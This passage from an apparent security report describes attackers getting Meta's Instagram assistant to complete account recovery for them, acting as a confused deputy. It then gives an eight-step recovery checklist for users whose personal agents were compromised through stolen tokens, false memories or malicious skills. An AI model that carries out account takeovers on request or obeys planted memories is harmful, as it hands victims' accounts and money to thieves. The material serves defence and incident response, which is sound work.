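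Willison (2026) agrees that this hardly counts as prompt injection, since the attackers asked directly for what they wanted rather than hiding instructions in a document. He blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system that let it complete the whole account recovery process. In Hardy's terms, the assistant was a confused deputy acting with Meta's authority.

A second login factor would have protected the victims. Meta and the attackers both said that the method failed on accounts that had one, and according to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message would probably have been enough. Careful choices about their own AI agents would not have protected the victims, because the attack didn't depend on their having used one.

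### After a compromise

Turning off the faulty assistant was not enough to end the Instagram incident, because attackers could still have had working password reset links. On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the assistant and also cancelled all links issued through the faulty route. It put the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the assistant's faulty check before turning the assistant back on.

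People who use personal agents face the same problem after a patch. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. A false memory stays in the agent until someone deletes it, and an outsider with access to a shared folder keeps that access. A sensible order of steps for the user is:

1. **Stop the agent.** Disconnect it and cancel its scheduled tasks. Closing the app may not be enough, since Muse keeps working on Meta's servers. Keep the activity log, which may show what the attacker did.
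2. **Use a clean device.** If the computer may have malware on it, carry out the remaining steps on another one. Otherwise the thief may simply capture the new passwords.
3. **Secure the email account.** Change its password, sign out all other sessions and turn on a second login factor. Remove any forwarding rules or recovery addresses that the attacker may have added. Email comes before other accounts because a thief who can still read the inbox can reset their passwords again.
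4. **Revoke tokens and keys.** Do this at the service that issued them, because removing a connector from the agent may delete only the agent's copy. Changing a password doesn't cancel these tokens at every service. Cancel the login to the agent itself as well, which was what Wardle's attack captured.
5. **Protect money.** Cancel any exposed cards and check recent orders. If a payment is already under way, call the bank before doing anything else.
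6. **Check the other accounts.** Change passwords that the agent held or that appear in the mailbox. Look for unfamiliar devices, shared files and changed delivery addresses.
7. **Clean the agent.** Delete unfamiliar memories and add-ons, and clear the browser history if the agent uses it. If it is hard to tell which memories are false, delete all of them. A rule left in memory could start the attack again.
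8. **Update and reconnect.** Install the patch before turning the agent back on, and connect only the services it needs.

After NebuSec's attack on Muse, a user would have needed to replace every token in the credential store even if Meta had already patched the browser and kernel. Someone who installed a malicious OpenClaw skill would have to treat every password on that computer as stolen.

None of these steps recovers mail that a thief has already copied. The user can make that mail less useful by changing any passwords and cancelling any cards that appear in it. If it includes a passport scan, the user can ask the issuing authority whether to replace the passport. Friends and colleagues whose messages were in the mailbox may need a warning, because a thief who has read years of correspondence can write a convincing email in the user's name from any address.
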